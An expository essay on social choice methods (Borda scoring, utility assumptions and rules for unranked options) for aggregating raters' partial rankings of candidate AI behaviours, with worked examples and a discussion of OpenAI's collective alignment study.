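# Turning Partial Rankings from Many Raters into Utility Scores for AI Behaviour

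## Raters, candidate behaviours and unfinished rankings

Scoring AI behaviour from partial rankings is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how many people's preferences combine into a collective decision. A developer who wants to know how an AI system should behave shows people a list of candidate behaviours and asks each person to rank them. Many people rank only their first few choices. The developer must then turn these unfinished rankings into one number per behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviours that are better for the raters as a group.

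A *rater* is a person whose ranking is one input to this calculation, and an *option* is one behaviour on the list. Options vary widely in scope. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that developers usually ask people to choose among a few responses to a single prompt. They add that the list could in principle contain every possible response, or probability distributions over responses, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. An option can also be a written rule, or a policy that determines how the system behaves across a large class of conversations.

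Developers can use the scores to choose a default, the behaviour a user gets without asking for anything special. They can also use them to revise a written specification, by re-examining any passage that requires a low-scoring behaviour. Finally, they can use them to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict how desirable a response is and whose predictions are then used to train the AI system itself. Engineers tend to treat this last use as a statistical problem, in which each rater's judgement is a noisy measurement of one true quality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where raters really disagree, fitting a single reward model settles the disagreement in favour of some raters over others, whether or not anyone chose the rule for settling it.

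### Orders, utilities and Borda points

A ranking contains *ordinal* information, which is the order in which a rater places the options. *Cardinal* information also includes how much better one option is than another. Suppose two raters both rank three options in the order A, B, C. The first likes B almost as much as A and detests C, so her values on a scale from 0 to 1 are 1, 0.9 and 0. The second cares mainly about getting A, so his values are 1, 0.1 and 0. Their rankings are identical, but replacing A with B would lower the first rater's value by 0.1 and the second's by 0.9.

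A *utility* is a number that measures how good an option is for a rater. Unlike ranks, utilities measure how much better one option is than another, and they can be added across raters.

The simplest way to turn rankings into numbers is the *Borda score*. With m options on the list, a rater's choice in position i earns m − i points, so the first choice earns m − 1 and the last earns 0 (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024, *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*). An option's points from one rater equal the number of options that rater placed below it, and its score is the sum of its points over all raters.

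One might think that a developer could do without numbers and simply ask for the order that the group prefers. But a group's order does not follow from its members' rankings until someone picks a rule, and reasonable rules disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
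| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same rankings. Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next choice. It removes C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. In pairwise comparisons, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, which is A's one-vote lead over B, so B wins.

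A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between options are, even when the order is beyond dispute, and many decisions depend on those gaps. A developer may know of a drawback that the raters never considered, such as a risk of misuse, and has to judge whether the raters' preference for an option is strong enough to outweigh it. If one policy does better than another on some prompts and worse on others, the developer has to weigh the gains against the losses to compare them. Reward-model training also uses score differences, so two responses scored in the right order but with the wrong gap between them can still push the system too far.

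Adding utilities across people is legitimate only if everyone's numbers have the same unit, and rankings don't provide one. Suppose one rater gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0.4, while a second gives A 0.2 and B 0.7. The totals are 1.2 for A and 1.1 for B, so A wins. If we double the second rater's numbers to 0.4 and 1.4, the totals become 1.4 and 1.8, and B wins. Yet the second rater's ranking is the same, as is anything else he could report by comparing the options. Adding a constant to all of one rater's utilities doesn't change the winner, because it changes every option's total by the same amount.

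The Borda rule deals with the problem by stipulation, giving every rater's m candidate behaviours points from m − 1 to 0 in equal steps. A rater who cares strongly about the question therefore has as much influence as one who barely cares, and the step from first to second counts for as much as the step from third to fourth. Whether these points can be called utilities depends on what one assumes about the raters before seeing their rankings.

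### OpenAI's study of August 2025

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI collected rankings of this kind from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All the raters could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Each prompt had four candidate responses. OpenAI generated three to represent different realistic views of how best to answer and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o. Raters ranked the four and explained their ranking, in their own language if they wished. They also scored a set of ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own.

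OpenAI published the rankings along with the study. Raters ordered each set of responses twice, once by their own preference and once by what they thought best for the world, and they could declare ties. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Response A covered the environmental, medical, ethical and cultural considerations and left the decision to the reader. B defended eating beef as a personal right, C defended it as cultural heritage, and D told people to stop because cows suffer. Fourteen raters ranked these four by their own preference. Seven put A alone at the top, five put B there, one chose C, and one tied A with B. Twelve ranked D last, alone or in a tie.

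The exercise was meant to check the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it an evolving document that contains both background values and explicit rules. The raters did not have to read it. OpenAI built a reasoning model, called the Model Spec Ranker, that received the Spec and ranked the same four responses according to it. OpenAI then compared the model's rankings with the raters'.

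With GPT-5 Thinking as the Ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of responses, the usual unit for comparing two rankings, random guessing would give 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and many of the Spec's sentences can be interpreted in several ways. OpenAI points out that the Ranker had earlier training on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

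OpenAI tried two procedures for turning disagreements into changes to the text. In the automated one, a reasoning model examined the cases where the raters and the Ranker disagreed, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the Ranker's order closer to the raters'. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and reasons as a whole and drafted changes by hand. A model then checked whether the raters' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed points that the automated procedure missed, for example that the raters would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

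Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals from both procedures against safety policy and practical constraints. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, lists the results. OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. It rejected political content tailored to particular recipients, which many raters had favoured, because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed erotica for consenting adults, which also had wide support among the raters, until it had done more work on safeguards.

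That study used the rankings mainly to locate disagreements with a document. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) came closer to a score for each response in a follow-up, *CoVal*. They asked 982 people, some of whom had taken part in the first study, to rank three responses per prompt on a set of 140 prompts. They then tested whether criteria that the first raters had written and rated for strength could predict the new rankings. This required one collective ranking per prompt, so they averaged each response's position across raters and ordered the responses by that average.

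For complete rankings without ties, this procedure gives the same order as the Borda score. With m options, an option gets m − i Borda points from each rater who ranks it in position i. If its average position among n raters is p, its total is n(m − p), so the option with the lowest average position has the highest score. Borda aggregation is therefore already used to order responses in AI data, though not under that name.

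### Why longer lists produce truncated rankings

A rater can reasonably rank all of three or four responses, but the work grows quickly as the list gets longer. Four options have 24 possible orders. If a rater compares two options at a time, each answer at best halves the number of orders still possible, so a full ranking of four can require five comparisons. With 20 options the number rises to at least 62, and with 64 to about 300.

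Lists of policies easily reach that length. Suppose a specification leaves six yes-or-no questions open, such as whether the assistant may write erotica for adults or tailor a political message to its reader. The answers combine into 2⁶ = 64 different policies. Conitzer and colleagues note that this kind of growth is familiar from votes on several propositions at once. A policy is also harder to judge than a response. A rater can read a response in a minute, but the merits of a policy depend on how it works out in thousands of conversations that the rater has to imagine. Most people could pick their two or three favourite policies, but far fewer could say whether the thirty-first is better than the thirty-second, and forced answers would be close to noise.

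Such a rater can supply a *truncated ranking*, which orders the top k of m options and leaves out the other m − k, called that rater's *unranked options*. An option that one rater leaves unranked may be another's first choice. The length k may differ between raters, and the organiser may limit it, as in the elections that Zhou and colleagues study, where each ballot contains at most t names.

Zhou and colleagues add to their definition the convention that all unranked options on a ballot are tied with one another and worse than every option the voter ranked. Placing them last is natural when a rater has clearly read the whole list and picked out the best. Treating them as tied is a stronger claim, because a rater who stops after two options may still have firm views about the rest. Any rule for scoring unranked options has to substitute some number for those views.

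Conitzer and colleagues propose that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's preferences and values, and usable for aligning an AI system. They include partial rankings among the formats that raters might be allowed to choose. A truncated ranking is more natural to give than a complete one when the list is long, but it is less informative because it leaves some behaviours unranked. It is usable only if there is a sound way to score those behaviours.

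None of the works discussed here reports a project that scored whole AI policies from truncated rankings. OpenAI's raters ordered complete lists of responses, while Zhou and colleagues prove theorems about elections. The mathematics of truncated ballots also applies to AI behaviour, because it deals only with lists and positions. How raters of AI behaviour use blanks is an empirical question, and evidence from elections supports only a guess.

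### One hundred ballots

A small invented case makes the later calculations easier to follow. A user asks an AI assistant whom to vote for in a coming election, and the developer has four options for the assistant's default behaviour:

- A: the assistant names a candidate.
- B: it sets out the main arguments on each side.
- C: it asks what the user cares about and then compares the candidates on those points.
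- D: it declines to answer.

One hundred raters receive the list and may rank as many options as they like. Their ballots look like this, with a dash for each place that a rater left empty:

| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | – | – | – |
| 20 | B | – | – | – |
| 20 | B | C | D | A |
| 10 | C | D | B | A |
| 10 | C | A | D | B |

Forty ballots are complete. The other sixty rank only one of the four options (m = 4, k = 1). Two raters can both list only A and still disagree about the other options. One may think C is nearly as good as A, since both give the user practical help with the decision, and may find D useless. The other may want the assistant either to commit itself or to keep quiet, and would put D second.

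C and D are each unranked on 60 ballots, B on 40 and A on 20. Every point that a scoring rule gives an unranked option therefore adds 60 points to C's and D's totals, 40 to B's and 20 to A's.

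## From a complete ranking to utility scores

The forty complete ballots in the example show the order in which each rater ranks the options, but not how much more the rater likes one option than the next, so converting them to utilities requires an assumption about how much people tend to like the options on such a list.

The usual choice is the *equiprobable-utility assumption*, which says that before anyone sees the rankings, each rater's utilities for the options are independent and uniformly distributed on one common scale, such as 0 to 1. "Uniformly distributed" means that a utility is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of equal length, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.6. "Independent" means that knowing how much a rater likes one option gives no information about how much she likes another.

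### Evenly spaced utilities

If one rater's utilities for m options are drawn at random between 0 and 1, they divide that interval into m + 1 pieces. The pieces differ in length on any one draw, but they have the same length on average. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof. If m + 1 points are placed at random on a circle of circumference 1, all the arcs between neighbouring points have the same average length, by symmetry. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line from 0 to 1. The cut point becomes both ends of the line, and the other m points are the utilities. The m + 1 pieces add up to 1, so each has an average length of 1/(m + 1).

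The rater's first choice has m pieces below it, the second choice has m − 1, and the last has one. The expected utility of the option in place j is therefore

(m + 1 − j)/(m + 1).

With four options, the expected utilities from first place to last are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The Borda points for the same places are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding 1 to the points and dividing by 5 gives the expected utility. This conversion is the same for every ballot, so the options always end up in the same order under both methods.

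These values are averages, and an individual rater's utilities can be far from them. The utility of a second choice among four has an expected value of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so second choices worth 0.4 or 0.8 are common. The method relies on such errors cancelling out over many raters.

### What a ranking leaves unknown

The figure of 0.8 is the average of the highest of four random draws. It might not still hold once a rater has reported that B is the highest, because raters who write B, C, D, A may tend to have different utilities from other raters.

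Because we assume that every option's utility comes from the same distribution, a rater's ranking gives no information about how widely spaced their utilities are. Suppose a rater's four utilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, in some order. All 24 ways to assign these values to A, B, C and D are equally likely. The same is true of a rater whose utilities are 0.55, 0.54, 0.53 and 0.52, so both raters are equally likely to write B, C, D, A. The ranking shows which option has the highest utility but not how high it is, so the expected utilities for the four places are the same after the ranking as before it.

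The developer wants the option with the highest total utility over all raters. The total itself is unknown, but its expected value is the sum of the raters' expected utilities. If the raters are also independent of one another, one rater's ballot gives no information about another's utilities, so each contribution depends only on that rater's own ballot. For the forty complete ballots the results are:

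| Option | Places on the 40 ballots | Borda score | Expected total utility | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 first, 20 second | 100 | 28 | 0.70 |
| B | 20 first, 10 third, 10 last | 70 | 22 | 0.55 |
| D | 10 second, 30 third | 50 | 18 | 0.45 |
| A | 10 second, 30 last | 20 | 12 | 0.30 |

C has the highest expected total given everything on the ballots, so any method that picks another option from the same ballots picks one with a lower expected total.

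The raters don't all have to care equally about the question. Suppose each rater's utilities are multiplied by a personal intensity that the developer can't observe. If intensity has the same average for every rater and is unrelated to how they rank the options, it multiplies every ballot's expected utilities by the same number and doesn't change the order of the options. The Borda rule is thus right to treat raters equally when the developer doesn't know who cares more. Equal treatment stops being right if, say, the raters who want the assistant to name a candidate are known to care twice as much as the rest.

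### The theorems and their conditions

Laplace argued along these lines in lectures in 1795. The modern treatment begins with Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), which assumes independent uniform utilities and measures how well different voting systems serve the voters. Weber took the amount by which the winner's expected total utility exceeds that of a randomly picked option, and divided it by the same excess for the option with the highest total utility. He called this ratio, in the limit of very many voters, the system's *effectiveness*. It is 100% for a system that always finds the best option and 0% for a random choice. *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, by the GitHub user endolith, transcribes his definitions and results.

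With m options, the Borda rule has an effectiveness of √(m/(m + 1)). *Plurality*, in which each voter's first choice gets one point and the other options get none, has an effectiveness of √(3m)/(m + 1).

| Options | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 4 | 69.28% | 89.44% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 95.35% |

For any two options, their places on one rater's ballot account for m/(m + 1) of the variance in the difference between that rater's two utilities. The effectiveness given by the Borda formula is the square root of this fraction. If raters rank the whole list, longer lists help because each option is compared with more of the others. Fifth place out of ten therefore locates a utility more precisely than second out of three.

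Weber found that with three options, a system in which each voter votes either for one option or against one reaches 87.50%, slightly more than Borda. A voter does best to vote for her favourite if her middle option is closer in utility to her least favourite, and against her least favourite if it is closer to her favourite. Her ballot therefore contains a little cardinal information that a ranking can't express, and this outweighs the loss of part of the order.

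According to Boutilier and colleagues, Weber proved that Borda has the highest effectiveness among *scoring rules*, methods that award a fixed number of points for each place and add them up, as the number of raters grows. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, under Weber's assumptions, Borda maximises expected total utility for any number of raters among all methods of choosing a winner from rankings, including those that don't award points.

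They also considered a weaker assumption, that the raters' utility functions are independent draws from the same *neutral* distribution, meaning that swapping the names of the options changes no probability. A single rater's utilities may then be correlated and need not be uniform. The best method is still a scoring rule, and the points for place j are the expected utility of an option that a rater puts in place j. Uniformity is used only to make these expected utilities evenly spaced, which gives Borda.

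Under neutrality, no option is favoured in advance, so every possible ranking is equally likely. Social choice theorists call this the impartial culture assumption, and Boutilier and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic. It also implies that with many raters the choice of option hardly matters, because all the options have about the same average utility. For four options and 40 raters, Weber's formula for the best option's expected total gives an average utility of about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for an option picked at random. In the forty complete ballots, C averages 0.70 and A averages 0.30, a spread that would hardly ever arise if all rankings were equally likely.

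But the conversion from places to utilities can still be valid if this prediction fails. It requires only that, given the rankings, the expected utility of an option in place j doesn't depend on which option it is or who ranked it there. Even if every rater puts A last, a last place could still be worth 0.2 on average, so lopsided ballots are not evidence against even spacing. The conversion fails if a last place implies a different expected utility for different options, for example if raters who put A last think it dangerous while raters who put B last find it only a little dull.

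### Best-off and worst-off raters

Everything above assumes that the goal is to maximize total utility. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer compared this goal with two others: maximizing the utility of the rater who likes the chosen option most, and maximizing the utility of the rater who likes it least. They assumed that all utilities are drawn independently from one continuous distribution on the scale from 0 to 1, which need not be uniform.

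For total utility, they too found that the best method is a scoring rule whose points follow the expected utilities of the places. For the best-off rater, plurality has the highest probability of choosing the right option, whatever the distribution. For the worst-off rater, they proved that *negative voting*, which gives one point to every option except the last, is the method most likely to avoid the worst choice when the distribution is symmetric. In a symmetric distribution, utilities are as likely to lie a given distance above the midpoint as below it. They had no proof for the exponential distribution, which is asymmetric, but negative voting generally performed best in their simulations.

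On the forty complete ballots, B and C tie under plurality with 20 first places each. C and D tie under negative voting because nobody ranked either one last. A developer who mainly wants to avoid a default that some users find very bad has a reason to look at last places separately, even if C also wins on total utility.

*On the Justice of Voting Systems* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2006), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which two raters rank three options, one as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. With uniformly distributed utilities, every option has an expected total of 1 (0.75 + 0.25 for A and C, 0.5 + 0.5 for B), and Borda gives each of them 2 points. Yet B has the highest actual total only 30% of the time, against 35% each for A and C. Both raters place B in the middle, so its total tends to be closer to A's and C's than those two are to each other, and it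 is highest less often. If the raters' welfare depends on whichever of them is worse off, B is the best option 60% of the time, but if it depends on whichever is better off, B is never best, because each rater has an option she likes more.

For two raters, three options and uniform utilities, Apesteguia and colleagues calculated how often each rule picks the option with the highest total. Borda does so 73.9% of the time, plurality 64.2%, and a rule that gives the middle place slightly less than half the points of first place 74.3%. Borda still maximises the expected total, but in so small a group the slightly top-heavy rule is more likely to pick the best option because it breaks ties like the one above in favour of divisive options.

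### The maximum-entropy argument

The theorems show what follows from uniform utilities but give no reason to assume them. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Wei (2021) offer one in *Ranking-Based Voting Revisited*. They define utility using gambles between a very bad outcome, worse than anything on the list, and a very good one, better than anything on the list. An option has a utility of 0.6 for a rater if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the very good outcome and a 40% chance of the very bad one.

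Many sets of utilities fit the same ranking, so the developer needs a probability distribution over them. Kosheleva and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, arguing that any other choice would add knowledge the developer doesn't have. Among distributions over utilities between 0 and 1 that follow the ranking, the uniform one has the greatest entropy. Its expected utilities are evenly spaced, so adding them up across raters gives the Borda order.

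Kosheleva and colleagues justify adding the raters' utilities only when utility is *transferable*, meaning that those who gain from a decision can compensate those who lose. For example, a city can use some of the benefits of a new road to help residents inconvenienced by its construction. Where compensation is impossible, they multiply the utilities instead, following John Nash's bargaining solution. This amounts to adding the logarithm of (Borda points + 1) over the ballots. With four options, the places are then worth 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, so half of the range lies between the last two places.

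Users who like an assistant's default answer can't easily compensate those who dislike it, so on this reasoning a developer should perhaps multiply the raters' utilities. However, the product requires a starting point that every rater considers worse than every option. Kosheleva and colleagues take this starting point to be doing nothing, but some raters may well prefer the assistant's present behaviour to several of the options, and then the product has no natural zero. A developer can instead add the utilities as an ethical choice, on the grounds that everyone's gains and losses should count equally.

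### Other distributions, other scores

Maximum entropy gives the uniform distribution here because the only constraint is that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Different constraints would give a different distribution, and so different scores.

One natural constraint is that each rater's utilities add up to 1, as if everyone had the same number of points to divide among the options. Boutilier and colleagues adopt it in another part of their paper so that no rater has more weight than another. Suppose that all such divisions are equally likely, and that a rater has ranked four options. The divisions that fit her ranking form a region with four corners. At one corner her first choice has everything. At the next, her top two have a half each, then her top three have a third each, and finally all four have a quarter. The expected division is the centre of the region, which is the average of the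 corners. Her first choice gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.521, and the others get 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. In general, place j gets

(1/m)(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/m).

Decision analysts call these numbers *rank-order centroid weights*. Barron and Barrett studied them as a way to weight the criteria in a decision when the decision-maker can only rank the criteria by importance.

The same proportions follow from a different assumption, that the utilities are independent and have an *exponential* distribution. This distribution has no upper limit and makes high values progressively rarer, so it describes a list on which most options are mediocre and a few are excellent. In units of the average utility, the formula that Apesteguia and colleagues give for the expected gaps produces 1 between first and second place, 1/2 between second and third, and 1/3 between third and fourth. The fourth option's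 expected utility is 1/4. Adding up from the bottom gives expected utilities of 2.083, 1.083, 0.583 and 0.25, which are the centroid weights multiplied by four.

Utilities may also follow a normal distribution, with most options near the average and few at either extreme. The expected values for four options, in standard deviations from the average, are about 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03. Apesteguia and colleagues observe that the gaps between neighbouring options are then largest at both ends. The effect is stronger under the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that the averages for the first and last places don't exist. They report that the best rule then tends to distinguish only the top option, the bottom option and the group in between. Strictly, this is a limiting case, because points can't equal an average that doesn't exist.

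Only the relative sizes of the steps affect the order of the options, so the last column of the table puts each set of scores on a scale from 1 for first place to 0 for last:

| Assumption | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform (Borda) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Sum to 1, all divisions equally likely | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 | 1, 0.45, 0.18, 0 |
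| Independent and exponential | 2.083 | 1.083 | 0.583 | 0.250 | 1, 0.45, 0.18, 0 |
| Independent and normal | 1.03 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.03 | 1, 0.64, 0.36, 0 |

The centroid weights favour strong first choices. More than half of their range lies between first and second place, compared with a third for Borda and 36% for normal utilities. Normal utilities reward a first place only slightly more than Borda does, and they penalise a last place by the same extra amount.

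These differences can change the winner. Suppose that A comes first on half of a new set of ballots and last on the other half, C comes second on all of them, and B and D share the remaining places equally. C wins with uniform utilities, averaging 0.60 to A's 0.50, and with normal utilities, averaging 0.30 to A's 0. With centroid weights, A wins, averaging 0.292 to C's 0.271. A developer who used centroid weights would therefore have the assistant name a candidate, although half the raters consider that the worst of the four answers.

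The contrast grows on longer lists. With the 64 policies in the earlier example, the step from first to second place covers 1.6% of the range of Borda points but 21% of the range of centroid weights.

The weights are so steep because every rater must have the same total. Other ways of equalising raters don't have that effect. If each rater's best option counts as 1 and her worst as 0, with the others independent and uniform between them, the expected utilities are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which is the Borda rule again. The two methods also differ when a rater thinks three of the four answers are excellent and the fourth useless. She can give each excellent answer only a third of a point if totals are equal, but nearly a full point if the endpoints are fixed.

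Some lists of AI behaviours probably have the opposite shape from the exponential one, with the long tail at the bottom, as when most of the candidate answers are acceptable and one would do real harm. Reversing the exponential steps gives rescaled scores of 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0, and C then beats A by 0.82 to 0.50. These scores favour options that few raters put last.

### The dispute over indifference

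The step from ignorance to a uniform distribution applies the *principle of indifference*, by which possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The standard objection is that its results depend on how one describes the possibilities.

Suppose raters show how much they like an answer by moving a slider from 0 to 1, and the benefit to them is the square of the slider's position. A developer who knows nothing about either quantity might assume that the benefits are uniformly distributed, or that the slider positions are. If the benefits are uniform, a quarter of them lie below 0.25, and the expected benefits of the four places in the ranking are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the slider positions are uniform, half of the benefits lie below 0.25, and the expected benefits are about 0.67, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.07. The developer can't find out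 which assumption is right by collecting more rankings, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order.

A utility's percentile is the share of the distribution that lies below it. Percentiles are uniform for any continuous distribution of utilities, so an option in place j always has an expected percentile of (m + 1 − j)/(m + 1). Borda scores therefore give the correct average percentiles under any such distribution, even when they give the wrong average utilities. For example, a rater may care much more about a move from the 90th to the 100th percentile than about one from the 50th to the 60th.

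The definition of utility by gambles provides a good reply. As Kosheleva and colleagues point out, choosing different very good and very bad outcomes only multiplies a rater's utilities by a positive number and adds a constant. Squaring is not such a change. A rater who is indifferent between an answer and a 60% chance of the very good outcome would not accept a 36% chance instead. So the slider and the percentile are not alternative scales for utility, and the developer should apply any assumption of uniformity to utility itself. Multiplying and adding constants keeps a uniform distribution uniform, so the choice of outcomes doesn't affect the Borda order as long as all raters share the same scale.

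This answers the complaint that the scale is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that utilities are uniform on the right scale. A developer who knows nothing about the options can swap their names without changing anything she knows, which is a good reason for neutrality and hence for using some scoring rule. But no similar swap exchanges utilities near 0 with utilities near the middle, and nothing in the definition of utility makes an indifference point of 5% as likely as one of 50%.

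A weaker symmetry assumption also leads to the Borda rule when there are three options. If the developer can't tell whether the list contains a few excellent options among mediocre ones or a few terrible options among good ones, she can give every distribution the same probability as its mirror image. With three options, averaging the two always puts the middle place exactly halfway between the others, as the Borda rule does. Apesteguia and colleagues derive the same result for three options from any symmetric distribution. The result applies to the three-response prompts in the CoVal study, where the researchers averaged each response's position.

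With four options, the symmetry only limits the scores to a range. If a rater's utilities are independent, second place lies between 0.50 and 0.71 of the way from last to first. Its Borda score is 0.67, and averaging the exponential scores with their mirror image gives 0.64. The upper limit corresponds to a rater who finds each option either perfect or worthless with equal probability, while distributions with very heavy tails approach the lower limit. Throughout this range, C, which is always second, scores higher than A, which is first on half the ballots and last on the other half.

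This is the best defence of Borda scores for complete rankings, because it assumes only that we don't know which way the distribution leans, not that we know its whole shape. The defence is weaker when developers do know which way it leans. They write the candidate behaviours themselves, so they often know whether a list contains one outstanding answer or one harmful one. Centroid weights are closer to the truth than Borda points if there is one outstanding answer, and the mirror image of those weights is closer if there is one harmful answer. A developer who isn't sure can calculate all three sets of scores and see whether the same option wins.

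## Scoring the options a rater leaves unranked

The developer can score the forty complete ballots in the example directly. The other sixty name only one answer each, so before using them she has to decide what score to give the unranked answers.

The usual methods follow the convention that unranked options tie below the ranked ones, so they give every unranked option on a ballot the same number of points. The number varies by method.

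### Three rules

Suppose a rater ranks k of m options. Under all three of the common rules, the ranked options get their usual Borda points, from m − 1 for the first choice down to m − k for the last one ranked. The rules differ only in what they give each unranked option:

| Rule | Points for each unranked option | A ballot that names one option out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
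| Averaged | (m − k − 1)/2 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Optimistic | m − k − 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2 |

The *pessimistic rule* treats every unranked option as if the rater had put it last. The *optimistic rule* treats each one as if it were in the next free place. The *averaged rule* splits the points that the ranked options didn't use, m − k − 1 down to 0, equally among the unranked options.

Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) show in *The Borda class* that each rule extends a different way of counting ordinary Borda points. On a complete ballot, an option's points equal the number of options below it, which is the same as m − 1 minus the number above it. On a truncated ballot, the two counts differ for unranked options. An unranked option has no options ranked below it, which gives 0 points, but only the k ranked options above it, which gives m − 1 − k. The averaged rule takes the mean of these two scores.

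According to *Campaigns for Lazy Voters* (Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2012), the pessimistic rule is the most popular in practice, and Slovenia and Kiribati use it to score truncated ballots. The Irish Green Party has used the optimistic rule to choose its leader. Terzopoulou and Endriss trace the averaged rule to the philosopher Michael Dummett's book *Principles of Electoral Reform* (1997).

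Different papers use the name "modified Borda" for different rules. Baumeister and colleagues use it for the optimistic rule. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, use it for the rule that gives unranked options 0 points, and they call the averaged rule the "average score modified Borda Count". Anyone using a result about modified Borda should check how the rule assigns points.

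The two rules are easy to confuse because the optimistic rule can also be written with 0 points for unranked options. Subtracting m − k − 1 from every option's points on a ballot leaves the ranked options with k, k − 1, …, 1 points and the unranked ones with 0. Every option loses the same amount on that ballot, so the differences between the totals don't change, even if other raters ranked more options or fewer. A rater who names one answer then gives it 1 point, while a rater who ranks all four gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. When a paper gives unranked options 0 points, its rule is pessimistic if the first choice gets m − 1 points on every ballot and optimistic if the first choice gets k.

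### The hundred ballots

On the sixty short ballots in the example, a blank is worth 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on the rule. The totals are:

| Option | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names a candidate | **140** | 160 | 180 |
| B: sets out the arguments | 130 | **170** | 210 |
| C: asks what the user cares about | 100 | 160 | **220** |
| D: declines to answer | 50 | 110 | 170 |

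Each rule produces a different winner from the same hundred ballots. A developer who used the Slovenian method would have the assistant name a candidate, while one who used the Irish Greens' method would have it ask about the user's priorities.

If a blank is worth s points, A's total is 140 + 20s, B's is 130 + 40s and C's is 100 + 60s. A wins if s is below 0.5, B wins if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and C wins if it is above 1.5. D can't win at any value of s, because it is unranked as often as C and its total is always 50 points lower.

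The choice of rule determines how much weight a short ballot has. On a ballot that names only A, the gap between A and each other option is 3 points under the pessimistic rule, 2 under the averaged rule and 1 under the optimistic rule. Complete ballots count the same under all three. A's forty supporters ranked only A, so the pessimistic rule gives them the most influence and the optimistic rule gives them a third as much.

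If all hundred raters had ranked only one option, the three rules would have agreed. Each rule would have given a rater's first choice a fixed lead over every other option, so the option with the most first places would have won. The rules disagree so much here because they add up ballots of different lengths.

### Why equiprobable utilities lead to the averaged rule

Under the equiprobable-utility assumption, the option in place j of a complete ranking of m options has an expected utility of (m + 1 − j)/(m + 1). If a rater ranks only her top k options, the rest occupy places k + 1 to m in an order she hasn't revealed.

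The assumption treats all the options alike, so every way of completing her ballot is equally likely. Each unranked option is then equally likely to be in any of the remaining places, and its expected utility is the mean of the expected utilities of those places. They run in equal steps from (m − k)/(m + 1) down to 1/(m + 1), so their mean is

(m − k + 1)/(2(m + 1)).

Multiplying this by m + 1 and subtracting 1 converts it into Borda points and gives (m − k − 1)/2, the same score as under the averaged rule.

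A shorter argument gives the same number. Once we know the utility of the last option the rater ranked, the utility of each unranked option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and that value, so on average it is half that value. If a rater ranks only one of four options, that option has an expected utility of 0.8 and each of the other three has 0.4.

The unranked answers get equal scores because their expected utilities are equal, but the rater may still prefer some to others. If her utilities are uniformly distributed, the best of her three unranked answers is worth 0.6 on average and the worst 0.2. The developer assigns 0.4 to each because the ballot doesn't show their order. The standard deviation for each unranked answer is about 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2 for an option that the rater has placed second.

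Unlike the derivation for complete rankings, this one assumes that *where a rater stops is unrelated to her utilities*. The assumption holds if the organiser asks everyone for exactly k options. It can also hold if raters choose where to stop. For example, A's supporters may be less patient than C's, as long as their impatience has nothing to do with how much they like A or the answers they left out. But if raters tend to stop when everything left is bad, or when everything left is fine, the assumption fails and a blank is worth something other than 0.4.

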